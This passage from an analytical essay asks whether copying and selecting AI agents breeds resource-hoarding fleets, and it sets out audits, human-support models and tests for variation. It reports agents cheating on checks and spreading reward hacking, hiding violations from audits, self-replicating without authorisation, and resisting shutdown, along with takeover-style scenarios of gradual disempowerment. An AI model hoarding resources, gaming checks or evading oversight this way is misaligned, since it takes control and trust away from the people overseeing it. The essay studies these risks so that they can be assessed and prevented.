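Audits can also change the mix among variants that would all meet the ceiling. Suppose the firm writes 100 new prompts, of which 50 are restrained, with an acquisitive rate of 0.1%, and 50 are acquisitive, with a rate of 0.9%. It tests each prompt on 300 orders and permanently rejects any prompt that leads to an acquisitive act. About 37 of the restrained prompts and 3 of the acquisitive ones pass, so the acquisitive share falls from 50% to 8%. With an advantage of 1.048 per cycle, the acquisitive prompts would need about 52 cycles to return to a 50% share. An audit like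 this makes premise 4 of the selection argument false, because it more than offsets the advantage of acquiring.

The test uses 30,000 orders and rejects 13 restrained prompts by chance. The rule on resubmission matters as much as the test. If the firm instead allowed ten attempts per prompt, nearly all the restrained prompts and about half of the acquisitive ones would pass, leaving the acquisitive share at about a third.

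Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. They also find that under stronger auditing, the violations that remain are better hidden. Their agents understand the rules and respond to them, whereas selection can favour agents that conceal violations without understanding anything about the rules. Durable evidence should still help in both cases, because it makes faking compliance harder. For example, a procurement firm could use suppliers' invoices as evidence, since its agents cannot edit them.

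### Auditing the whole fleet

To get these benefits, the firm should audit each configuration as it will run, with its prompt, memory, scripts, accounts and spending limit. Otherwise it could approve a model in the laboratory and then deploy it with forty notes that recommend keeping balances with suppliers. The test should also cover several sessions in a row. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent that can't act on a bad goal in its current environment can pass it to later agents through saved memory. If it can, an auditor who looked only at the first session would miss this.

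The firm should then weight each configuration's rate by the number of orders it handles, since the rates are per order. A simple average would be misleading if, for example, one configuration ran on 1,900 agents and another on 100. The firm should separately record how much each acquisitive act acquires. It should also have someone read the worst transcripts, since Anthropic's automated auditor missed two of the three saboteurs because of averaging.

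The firm can recalculate the fleet's average every cycle without repeating any tests, as long as the configurations have not changed. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.9%, the firm could set an alarm for when the second variant reaches a quarter of orders. At an advantage of 1.048, that would give the firm about 24 cycles to act before the average passed 0.5%. Configurations that learn from experience need new tests on a schedule, because a single good rating can change what they do.

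Results from deployment can show whether the audits still work. Williams and colleagues repeat their measurements after release and compare them with the forecast. A procurement firm could do the same with real orders. It could also adapt Ofria's solution and compare each lineage's holdings per order with those of its founding agent. If holdings keep rising while every configuration passes, the firm should suspect that it has been selecting agents that do well on the test.

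## Checking who decides which systems stay in use

A firm that selects agents for passing its tests can change its criteria, because people still decide which agents to copy. Premise 4 of the selection argument assumes that nobody uses this power to offset the advantage of acquiring more resources. Humans have selectively bred animals for thousands of years, usually to make them tamer.

### The domestication objection

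The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their case against Hendrycks on this comparison in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think the conditions are too easy to meet to predict much. They use Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian space*, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that undergo natural selection and those that don't. The dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. Wild animals are close to the standard case of natural selection, while most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but don't vary.

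Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be marginal too. Engineers often redesign systems in large leaps, and companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lineages. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose both which changes to try and which results to keep. The choice of what to keep matters more, because a breeder who breeds only from tame animals will get tamer ones even if the variation is random.

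Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they often kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from breeding. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, but it makes dogs less aggressive. People similarly decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses the minimal definition to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind.

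They also deny that competition necessarily makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode reactor safety.

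Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision for many generations could become selfish and resist being switched off.

Their argument is fairly convincing about instincts for dominance and self-preservation, but systems can accumulate resources without those instincts. The procurement firm's managers decide which agents to copy, so its fleet is fully domesticated, yet its agents still came to leave accounts open. Boudry and Friederich list profit incentives among the selection criteria that should give selfish systems no advantage. That makes sense for an agent that disobeys its owner, but spare machines may make an agent more profitable.

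### Breeders, ecosystems and the 2026 exchange

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The paper concludes from decades of experiments with digital organisms that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. In one such experiment, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them.

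Müller and colleagues think current AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds that humans set the coding tests that largely determined which of the system's agents reproduced. He is right about the published experiment, since the agents could not change the rule for choosing parents.

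Boudry also quotes and answers several of their objections to the comparison with domestication. One is that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. In reply, he points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs hold no money or accounts, so they are weak evidence about whether procurement agents would stay easy to control.

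Another objection is that anyone can copy and modify an AI model with public weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models spread. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central programme, and because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds. This is a good reply where breeders' aims differ, but companies in the same market all want profit. If spare computing time helps most of them earn it, they could all independently breed systems that hoard computing time.

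Müller and colleagues also warn that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement, and markets may favour speed over safety. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but he attributes the harm to human intentions, comparing it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. That is a large concession on premise 4. A tobacco company controls how its cigarettes are made, but smokers still get ill, because control over a product ensures only that it serves the aims of whoever controls it.

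*Domesticated, not feral* (2026), a letter to *PNAS* that condenses Boudry's essay, calls the trio's assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that making AI more useful tends to make it harder to control. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorisation. They say that evolution did not produce this ability, but that it could let AI systems move into the ecosystem scenario.

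Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that he attributes to excessive caution about nuclear power. He accepts that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, but says that breeders always worked this way until recently, choosing dogs by temperament and appearance without knowing any genetics.

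He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because whether the deception succeeds does not affect how far the model spreads. This is less convincing. GPT-4o stayed in service another six months partly because subscribers liked its style. And if a firm copies the prompts of its highest-earning agents, it will make more copies of a prompt that leads an agent to mislead customers profitably, even though the agent has no interest in the outcome.

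Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, one of several limits that Müller and colleagues propose. The two sides disagree mainly about how close such agents are to evolving in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet some have escaped human control anyway. But the procurement firm's agents can increase their holdings without escaping, so an assessor also needs to know what their breeders want.

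### Does the breeder want restraint?

A farmer who breeds cows for milk may end up with cows that eat more, and will accept this if the milk pays for the feed. Similarly, a manager who copies the agents with the highest revenue may accept a larger computing bill if the revenue covers it, or may never see the bill.

Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets were breeder scenarios, since the researchers set the payment rules and controlled all the copying. Nobody wanted agents that gave wrong answers, but the market that charged for tokens still produced them. The researchers expect such agents to do worse where somebody checks their work, but they note that in some fields people can't or don't.

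Breeders may also want restraint but face competition that makes it less profitable. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million a year if both stop their agents from hoarding. If only one firm allows hoarding, it earns $12 million and the other earns $7 million. If both allow it, the price of computing time rises and each earns $8 million. Each firm earns more by allowing hoarding whatever its rival does, so both are likely to allow it and earn $8 million, although both would prefer $10 million.

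Andrew Critch extends this kind of competition to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt AI tools that recommend business decisions, then let the tools manage staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade more and more with one another until they form a *production web* that can operate without anyone outside it. The web looks like ordinary economic success at first, but it gradually uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. By then, people depend on it too heavily to stop it.

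Critch does not blame any particular company or AI system. If one company slowed down, others would take over its role, so fixing a single system would not change the outcome. His story is an illustration rather than a forecast, and its later stages require governments to fail for a long time. The early stages are more relevant to premise 4. They are also more plausible, because each company's owners get the profits they asked for and have little reason to object.

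In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose the power to object as well as the motive. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence the rules. If they are right, accumulation makes premise 4 more likely to hold, because it weakens the people who might otherwise offset that accumulation.

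Aviation shows that competition need not have this effect, but several conditions that helped make flying safe don't apply to hoarding. Passengers care strongly about safety and hear about crashes. An airline bears the losses from its own mistakes, and its competitors have to follow the same regulations. By contrast, a procurement firm's customers neither know nor care how many idle machines its agents hold, other firms bear part of the cost through higher computing prices, and no regulator limits how many machines the agents can hold. Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft because it has so many uses and can fail in so many ways.

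### How much help human support can sustain

People who want restraint have to make up for the growth that restrained agents lose. Lo and Zhao calculate what this takes in a model of humans and AI, for any behaviour that benefits humans but slows a lineage's growth, such as releasing spare machines promptly. If human support goes equally to systems that help and systems that don't, selection never favours helping. Helping might make humans richer and lead them to support more AI, but the unhelpful lineages would gain just as much without slowing their own growth. Helping persists only if humans direct their support to the systems that help.

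In the simplest version of the model, a shared failure shuts down every copy in a lineage in a fraction p of cycles, and humans then restart only the copies that have been helping. In the other cycles, each copy that helps gives up a fraction c of its growth. If a fraction f of the copies help, the lineage grows by a factor proportional to f after a failure and to 1 − cf in a normal cycle. Its long-run growth rate is therefore, apart from a constant:

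p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

More helping protects the lineage against failures but slows it down the rest of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), so f = p/c

If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping reduces growth by 5%, selection favours lineages in which 40% of copies help, the ratio of the two rates. A lineage in which none help would die out at the first failure. But 60% of copies would contribute nothing, even if human judgement were perfect and the agents could not restart themselves. If failures occurred in 5% or more of cycles, selection would favour lineages in which every copy helps.

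In practice, humans make mistakes and some systems can repair themselves. Let s be the probability that humans restart a copy that helps, and 1 − s the probability that they restart one that doesn't. Let a be the lineage's capacity for self-repair, divided by the restoration that humans provide. The favoured share then becomes:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, selection favours no help at all. With the same 2% failure rate and 5% cost, the formula gives these shares:

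| Accuracy of human support, s | Self-repair relative to human support, a | Favoured share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 0 | 35% |
| 80% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | None |

Even without self-repair, selection favours giving no help if accuracy is below about 77.5%. Once self-repair is about 41% as effective as human support, even perfect accuracy makes no difference. If self-repair takes resources, a lineage may use them for that instead of for helping humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage switches completely as soon as self-repair provides more protection for the same resources.

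A growing fleet can have the same effect without any technical progress. Suppose a fixed number of engineers restart agents, and the agents' self-repair is initially 5% as effective as the engineers' help. With perfect judgement, the favoured share of copies that help is 35%. If the fleet grows eightfold, each agent gets an eighth as much help from the engineers, so self-repair becomes 40% as effective as that help and the favoured share falls below 1%. Accumulation can therefore weaken the support that was restraining it, unless the firm hires engineers as fast as it adds agents.

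Humans can avoid relying on failures by rewarding helpful systems in normal cycles. Suppose the reward is B, measured as a fraction of normal growth, and humans give it with the same accuracy s. Selection then favours helping by every copy if:

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If humans identify helpful copies with perfect accuracy, a 5% reward offsets the 5% disadvantage of helping. At 80% accuracy, they have to offer at least 8.3%, because unhelpful copies also receive some of the rewards. A procurement firm could offer such a reward by giving restrained agents a bonus when it ranks them. This is more promising than restoration alone, but the firm has to apply the bonus every cycle.

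Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions and have no measurements of p, c or s for real AI systems. The result f = p/c also assumes that copies in one lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. If all copies of a prompt act alike at the same time, a mixture no longer protects the lineage in the same way.

### When humans free-ride

Judging which systems deserve support takes time and money, and people who don't do it may benefit anyway. Suppose ten firms buy computing time in the same market. When one firm spends $10,000 a year checking its agents for hoarding, prices stay slightly lower and each of the ten firms saves $3,000. Together they save $30,000, but the firm that pays for the check loses $7,000. If all ten firms checked their agents, each would gain $20,000, but without an agreement probably none of them will.

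Lo and Zhao find a similar problem in their model when some humans judge AI systems carefully and others support them at random. Careful judgement takes effort, so if everybody shares its benefits equally, the careful humans do worse than the rest and their numbers dwindle until none are left. AI systems then no longer gain more support by helping.

Careful humans might persist by keeping some of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them. With a 2% failure rate, a 5% cost of helping and no self-repair, selection favours any help only if more than 55% of humans judge perfectly. Below that level, the AI systems don't help, so careful judgement brings no benefit. Above it, each additional careful human can increase both the help from AI and the reward for being careful. Careful judgement could therefore fail to spread even if it would sustain itself once most people practised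 it.

In the model, these habits spread over generations, as humans with one habit have more descendants than humans with the other. Firms can copy one another's policies in months. They can also do things the model leaves out, such as sharing the cost of an auditor or asking for a law that requires every firm to check. Firms face the same free-rider problem, but they can probably solve it more easily.

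### What happens when the controls end

Humans can also enforce restraint by penalising or withdrawing unhelpful systems, although a penalty that is too strong can favour systems that fake compliance. Suppose they succeed, then remove the controls and support all AI systems equally. Helping still costs 5% of growth and brings nothing in return, so each normal cycle multiplies the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems by 0.95. Ignoring rare failures, after 50 cycles this gives:

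0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

The ratio has fallen by more than 92%. Lo and Zhao treat 50 cycles as one human generation, which would be 25 years at two cycles a year. A firm that copies its agents every week would complete 50 cycles in less than a year.

The firm might not notice, though. If 99% of its agents were helpful when the controls ended, the ratio of helpful agents to the rest would fall from 99 to about 7.6, so 88% would still be helpful after 50 cycles. After another 50, only 37% would be. An assessor who checked once at the end of the first year could easily conclude that the controls were no longer needed.

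The share of helpful systems erodes more slowly if humans keep directing some support to them. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, each starting from a population that controls had made mostly helpful. After 50 cycles, the average helpful share was still at least 87% in each case, although selection was pushing it towards 48%, 38% or 20%. The median time to get within five percentage points of those levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles.

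Selection also can't spread a variant that no longer exists, so if the controls removed every acquisitive system, the population can move only as far as the least restrained variant that survived, unless new variants appear. An assessor should still ask what would make a firm relax its controls. The firm might cut the budget of the team that runs them, or a new owner might see no point in penalising profitable agents that have caused no trouble.

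### A checklist for the fourth premise

Rana and Singh warn that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. It also leaves out the breeder's aims. An assessor can instead ask four questions about each deployment:

| Question | Signs that somebody offsets the advantage | Signs that nobody does | Reasons to answer "unknown" |
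|---|---|---|---|
| What do buyers and managers reward? | Agents lose rank or funding for holding more than they need | Only revenue, speed or customer ratings count | The ranking combines several measures, and nobody has compared it with holdings |
| What can they observe? | Invoices show what each lineage holds | They see only prices and finished orders | Records cover machines but omit accounts or access |
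| Who pays for harm? | The team that runs an agent pays for its idle resources | Other teams, other firms or the public pay | Contracts do not assign the cost |
| Can rivals defect? | An enforced rule covers every competitor, or no competitor can take the work | A firm that allows hoarding can win business from one that doesn't | A rule exists, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to break it |

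"Buyers" includes anyone whose choices determine whether a system stays in use, such as a finance director who sets budgets. The observations also have to be fairly precise, because a noisy signal of performance was not enough for the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model economy.

Premise 4 holds if nobody rewards restraint or nobody can see enough to reward it. It fails if all four answers show that somebody offsets the advantage. An assessor should classify any other result as unknown, because people may be restraining the agents now but have little reason to continue.

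The premise clearly holds for the procurement firm, which ranks agents by earnings. Its managers do not see what the fleet holds, and the whole firm pays for idle machines. The premise might fail for a hospital that uses AI agents to schedule appointments. Suppose each department pays for its own agents' idle machines from a fixed computing budget, a single bill lists every reservation, and managers withdraw agents that reserve too much. The hospital's patients can't easily go elsewhere, so a more acquisitive rival has little chance to take its work.

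A bank that ranks trading agents by profit after computing costs would be harder to classify. It rewards restraint and can see what its agents hold, but its competitors may rank theirs by revenue alone. The assessor should record the premise as unknown, then check again whenever the bank loses business to those competitors or changes its ranking rule.

The copying records can show whether telling managers to favour restrained agents has any effect. In the earlier example of four procurement agents, each spare machine was associated with half an extra copy. Suppose the firm then gives managers this instruction and the figure falls to a quarter of a copy. If nothing else has changed, the managers are offsetting half of the advantage, so hoarding will still spread, but more slowly. To make premise 4 false, they would have to reduce the figure to zero or below.

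## Checking whether new variants keep appearing

When managers favour restrained agents, spare machines are less likely to lead to extra copies. A firm could also stop selection by removing the differences between its agents. Premise 2 of the selection argument would then be false, at least until a new difference appeared.

Selection can only eliminate existing variation. *Digitalizing breeding in plants* describes Wilhelm Johannsen's work from 1903 on *pure lines*, groups of self-pollinating plants that are almost identical genetically. Plants within a pure line differ only because their surroundings do, so breeding from the largest ones doesn't make the next generation larger. Similarly, if two identical procurement agents hold different numbers of machines because one happened to receive larger orders, copying the one with more machines won't make the next generation more acquisitive.

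### Sorting and continued change

Suppose a firm has 10,000 deployments, each with its own customised prompt. Nine thousand hold one spare machine each, 900 hold two and 100 hold five, which makes 11,300 spare machines. If the five-machine variant earns the most and the firm copies it exactly, every deployment eventually runs that variant and the fleet holds 50,000 spare machines. The total has more than quadrupled, but this one-off sorting among existing variants can't raise it further, because no agent holds six machines for the firm to copy.

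The fleet keeps changing only if new variants keep appearing. If a variant that holds six machines appears and takes over, the fleet gains another 10,000 machines, and this can repeat until an extra machine no longer brings a net benefit.

Sorting can produce an agent more acquisitive than any existing one if the firm mixes parts from different agents. One agent's prompt might add two spare machines, another's quote script might add two more, and a third's notes might add one, so a successor with all three parts would hold five more than an ordinary agent. Mixing can also make sorting last longer. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* describes mice bred for long shinbones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. The mice were still responding to selection after 17 generations, and the estimated limit was around 90 generations.

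Existing differences usually matter most at first. In yeast evolution experiments, existing genetic differences respond to selection before new mutations do, according to the review *Embracing Complexity*. Existing variation can also be very large. *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* estimates that new mutations alone would need roughly 4,500 to 8,500 generations to produce the differences among six strains of a small flowering plant. An assessor should therefore deal with the variants a firm already has before looking for rare new ones.

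*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes the best-known example of continued change, an experiment with bacteria. Lenski founded twelve populations in 1988 from almost identical ancestors, so new mutations had to supply all the variation. After 50,000 generations, a typical population's fitness had risen by about 70%. The gains slowed, but a curve with no upper limit fitted them better than a curve with one. The mutation rate also rose in half of the populations, which slightly sped up their gains. An AI lineage could similarly change faster if its prompts encouraged agents to rewrite their own instructions.

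But a competitive advantage can grow without the total growing. *The stagnation paradox* points out that Lenski's evolved bacteria, when grown separately, produced fewer cells than their ancestor did. Procurement agents could likewise keep getting better at taking machines from one another while the fleet's total number of machines stayed the same.

### How long the wait is

Suppose the firm has finished sorting and its 10,000 deployments are equally acquisitive. In each cycle, every deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a change that makes it more acquisitive and gives it a 5% advantage in copying. On average, the firm gets 0.1 such changes per cycle (10,000/100,000), or one every ten cycles.

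Most of these changes disappear by chance. A new variant starts as a single deployment, which might lose a customer or have a bad quarter before anyone copies it. Suppose the number of copies each deployment leaves follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with an average of 1.05. The chance that a new variant leaves no copies in the first cycle is then e^−1.05, or about 35%.

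Let p be the chance that the variant's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies do, which gives:

1 − p = e^(−1.05p)

When p is small, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − 1.05p + (1.05p)²/2. Solving for p gives 2 × 0.05/1.05², or about 9%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane simplified this to 2s, where s is the advantage, which gives the usual figure of 10%. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives a more precise formula, 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9, which comes to 9.4%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* confirmed, with 200,000 simulated runs for each value of s, that 2s overstates survival when the advantage is large.

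If one new change appears every ten cycles and each has a 10% chance of surviving, one variant establishes itself every hundred cycles on average, or every 25 years if cycles are quarterly. The variant could then take up to about 190 more cycles to grow from one deployment to half the fleet. The wait for a variant to establish itself also varies a lot, with a 37% chance that none does in the first hundred cycles.

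Uneven copying makes the wait longer. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the rule, in which a variant's chance of survival is about 2s divided by the variance in the number of copies. If a firm gives five copies each to the top 20% of its agents and none to the rest, the variance is 4. If luck mostly decides the ranking and the variant's advantage is still 5%, its chance of survival falls to about 2.5% and the average wait rises to 400 cycles. Choosing agents mostly by luck therefore protects the firm somewhat, but it also discards most of the improvements the firm would have wanted.

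### What shortens the wait

Firms rarely have to wait for accidents, because engineers change prompts on purpose. Agents can also learn new habits, and firms copy their rivals. The table shows how much difference each of these could make, using invented figures:

| Source of new variants | Acquisitive changes per cycle | Chance that each survives | Average wait for one to establish itself |
|---|---|---|---|
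| Accidents in 10,000 deployments | 0.1 | 10% | 100 cycles |
| Engineers reword 1,000 prompts per cycle, and one rewording in 1,000 is more acquisitive | 1 | 10% | 10 cycles |
| Ten firms of the same size copy whatever spreads at any of them | 1 | 10% | 10 cycles |
| Accidents, but shared memory passes each change to 20 deployments at once | 0.1 | 86% | 12 cycles |

A variant that spreads to 20 lines through shared memory disappears only if all 20 die out. Managers have the same effect when they roll out a promising prompt to 20 deployments at once. Engineers can lengthen the wait for an acquisitive variant by checking their rewordings for acquisitiveness, but they can't check accidental changes this way.

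Because models can be copied, a trait may need to arise only once. Cebrian found that only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models (0.218%) could also handle images. Among fine-tunes of models that could already handle images, 65.9% kept the ability, and these made up 94.5% of all fine-tunes that had it. An acquisitive habit could be similarly rare among new designs and still become common through inheritance.

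Learned changes can spread within a single cycle. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which cheated on a task to pass an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with no shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

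Keeping a supplier account open may be less tempting to imitate than cheating, which gave these agents an obvious shortcut. But if agents can see each other's work, the 10% survival rate is probably far too low, because a habit that many agents pick up at once is unlikely to disappear by chance.

### How much variety there is now

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 1.86 million open models on Hugging Face in 2025. Among fine-tunes and other derivatives, 15% have a different licence from their parent model and 23% have a different task.

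These changes mostly run in consistent directions. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original terms, and the child's documentation is about half as long as the parent's. Both trends concern licensing and documentation rather than behaviour, but they suggest that a developer's restrictions may be lost after several rounds of copying, and that the records an assessor needs become less detailed over time. If rewording similarly tended to make prompts more acquisitive, acquisitiveness would rise even without selection.

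Many models can still come from a few sources, as Cebrian found for image-and-text models. But Cebrian measured which models were derived from which, not how much each is used, and the two can differ a lot. On Hugging Face, the model with the most direct derivatives generates images, while the most downloaded model detects explicit images. An assessor would most like to know how many commercial agents run on each model, which neither figure measures.

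Even the leading models behave very differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so models from the same developer also vary. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so these may have an outsized influence on later variants.

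Cheating is only a loose proxy for acquisitiveness. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was a serious failure, but the agent was giving up storage rather than hoarding it. An agent could also hoard machines without breaking any rule. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports, counts reward hacking (6.0% of reports) separately from unauthorised access (6.6%), and none of its published categories is hoarding. Gray Swan's results therefore show that models differ greatly in their habits, which makes it likely that they also differ in acquisitiveness, but the results don't show by how much.

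### The case that variation is running out

Firms can copy digital agents exactly, which breeders of living things can't do. Suppose a hospital runs 500 copies of one frozen model with one locked prompt, no saved memory and no tools that agents can edit. Some copies will hold more machines than others by chance, but their successors won't inherit the difference, so selection among these agents has stopped and won't restart by itself.

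This is a strong reply to premise 2, but only if the firm freezes everything that agents inherit, not just the base model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) varied only the instructions against cheating in a cybersecurity test of 22 models. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no such instruction to 8.5% with the strictest one, although four models cheated more under instructions meant to stop them. A firm that runs one model with a hundred different prompts could therefore have a hundred variants.

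If the firm with 10,000 deployments freezes its prompts only after sorting, every agent will keep holding five spare machines. The firm would do better to choose a restrained prompt and freeze that one, even if that prompt earns less.

Relying on a few models reduces the number of variants, but when the developer releases an update, every deployment may change at once, with no early stage in which the change could die out. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 spread flattery in this way.

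Finally, budget rules can vary even if the agents are identical. Suppose two hospital departments start with the same number of machines and run the same frozen agents, but the second reinvests more of its earnings, so its number of machines grows by 10% per cycle, compared with 5% for the first. After 20 cycles, the second department has about 72% of the machines, but an assessor who compared only the agents would find no variation.

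### Testing whether variation has stopped

The simplest test is to compare files. The firm can calculate a fingerprint of every inherited item, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does. Each cycle, it can use these fingerprints to check that all deployments match an approved version. It should sometimes plant an altered prompt to test the check. The comparison has to include budget rules, which may exist only in a spreadsheet or a manager's head.

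If an outside supplier won't let the firm inspect its models' weights, the assessor can look for undeclared changes by comparing the models' answers. To test whether one language model descends from another, *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) draws 50 prompts from each of several datasets and collects five answers to each prompt. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) works out a whole family tree, but it assumes that the list of models is complete, which is often what an assessor needs to check.

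Another test is to try to breed for the trait in a closed copy of the system. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010) did this in *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, using two commercial lots of maize seed that breeders considered uniform. From each lot, they bred an early and a late population by repeatedly selecting and self-pollinating the earliest-flowering and latest-flowering plants. Within seven generations, three of the four populations had changed. In one lot, a single existing gene difference explained 35% of the variation among the late plants, although only one of 31 plants tested from the original seed carried it. New mutations probably also contributed.

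An assessor could similarly form one group by copying the agents with the most spare machines and another by copying those with the fewest, then give both groups the same orders. If the groups' numbers of spare machines diverge by more than chance would explain, some inherited difference remains. Testing both directions matters because one of the maize lots responded only to selection for late flowering.

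A short test can easily miss rare changes. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, once new mutations have built up. To be 95% confident that new acquisitive changes arise at a rate below 1 in 100,000 per deployment per cycle, an assessor would need to see none in about 300,000 deployment-cycles. A fleet of 10,000 would take 30 cycles to reach that total, and a fleet of 500 would take 600.

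Stable holdings are weaker evidence than matching files that the agents no longer differ. In some other breeding experiments with mice, the response to selection stopped after 20 to 25 generations, possibly because other pressures opposed it rather than because variation had run out. A firm's holdings might likewise level off because idle machines have become expensive. To find out, the assessor can lower the charge for idle machines in a closed test and keep copying the highest earners. If holdings rise again, the assessor should check whether each agent is responding to the lower charge or whether some variants are spreading. If variants are spreading, the firm never removed the differences, and its agents could start accumulating again whenever computing time gets cheaper.

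## Gathering evidence from simulated and deployed populations

Breeding one firm's agents in a closed test shows what could happen at that firm. To find out whether the selection argument holds more widely, researchers would have to run populations of safe agents under different copying rules and compare the resources each population accumulates.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Suppose researchers start with one frozen model that stops when told, has had myopic training with an impact penalty, and has passed a goal audit. They write prompts for 200 procurement agents. Half of the prompts lead agents to hold one spare machine, and the other half lead them to hold three. The rules allow five, so every agent complies. Each successor inherits its parent's prompt, slightly reworded. The researchers repeat the same safeguard tests every cycle and replace any agent that fails. They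 run four groups of populations that differ only in the copying rule:

| Group | Whom the researchers copy | What comparing it with random copying tests |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Agents that hold more | Whether the safeguards leave inherited differences for selection to act on |
| Earnings | Agents that earn more, whatever they hold | Whether holding more leads to more copies when a firm rewards only earnings |
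| Restraint | Agents that earn more after a charge for idle machines | Whether an owner can offset the advantage |
| Random | Agents drawn by lottery | – |

The population stays at 200 agents, but its budget for machines has to rise and fall with its earnings, because a fixed budget might prevent total holdings from rising whatever the effect of selection.

After each cycle, the researchers record total holdings, how concentrated they are, and each lineage's share of both agents and holdings. A common measure of concentration is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every agent holds the same amount and close to 1 if one agent holds nearly everything. Total holdings and concentration can change independently. If every agent went from one spare machine to three, the total would triple and the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.

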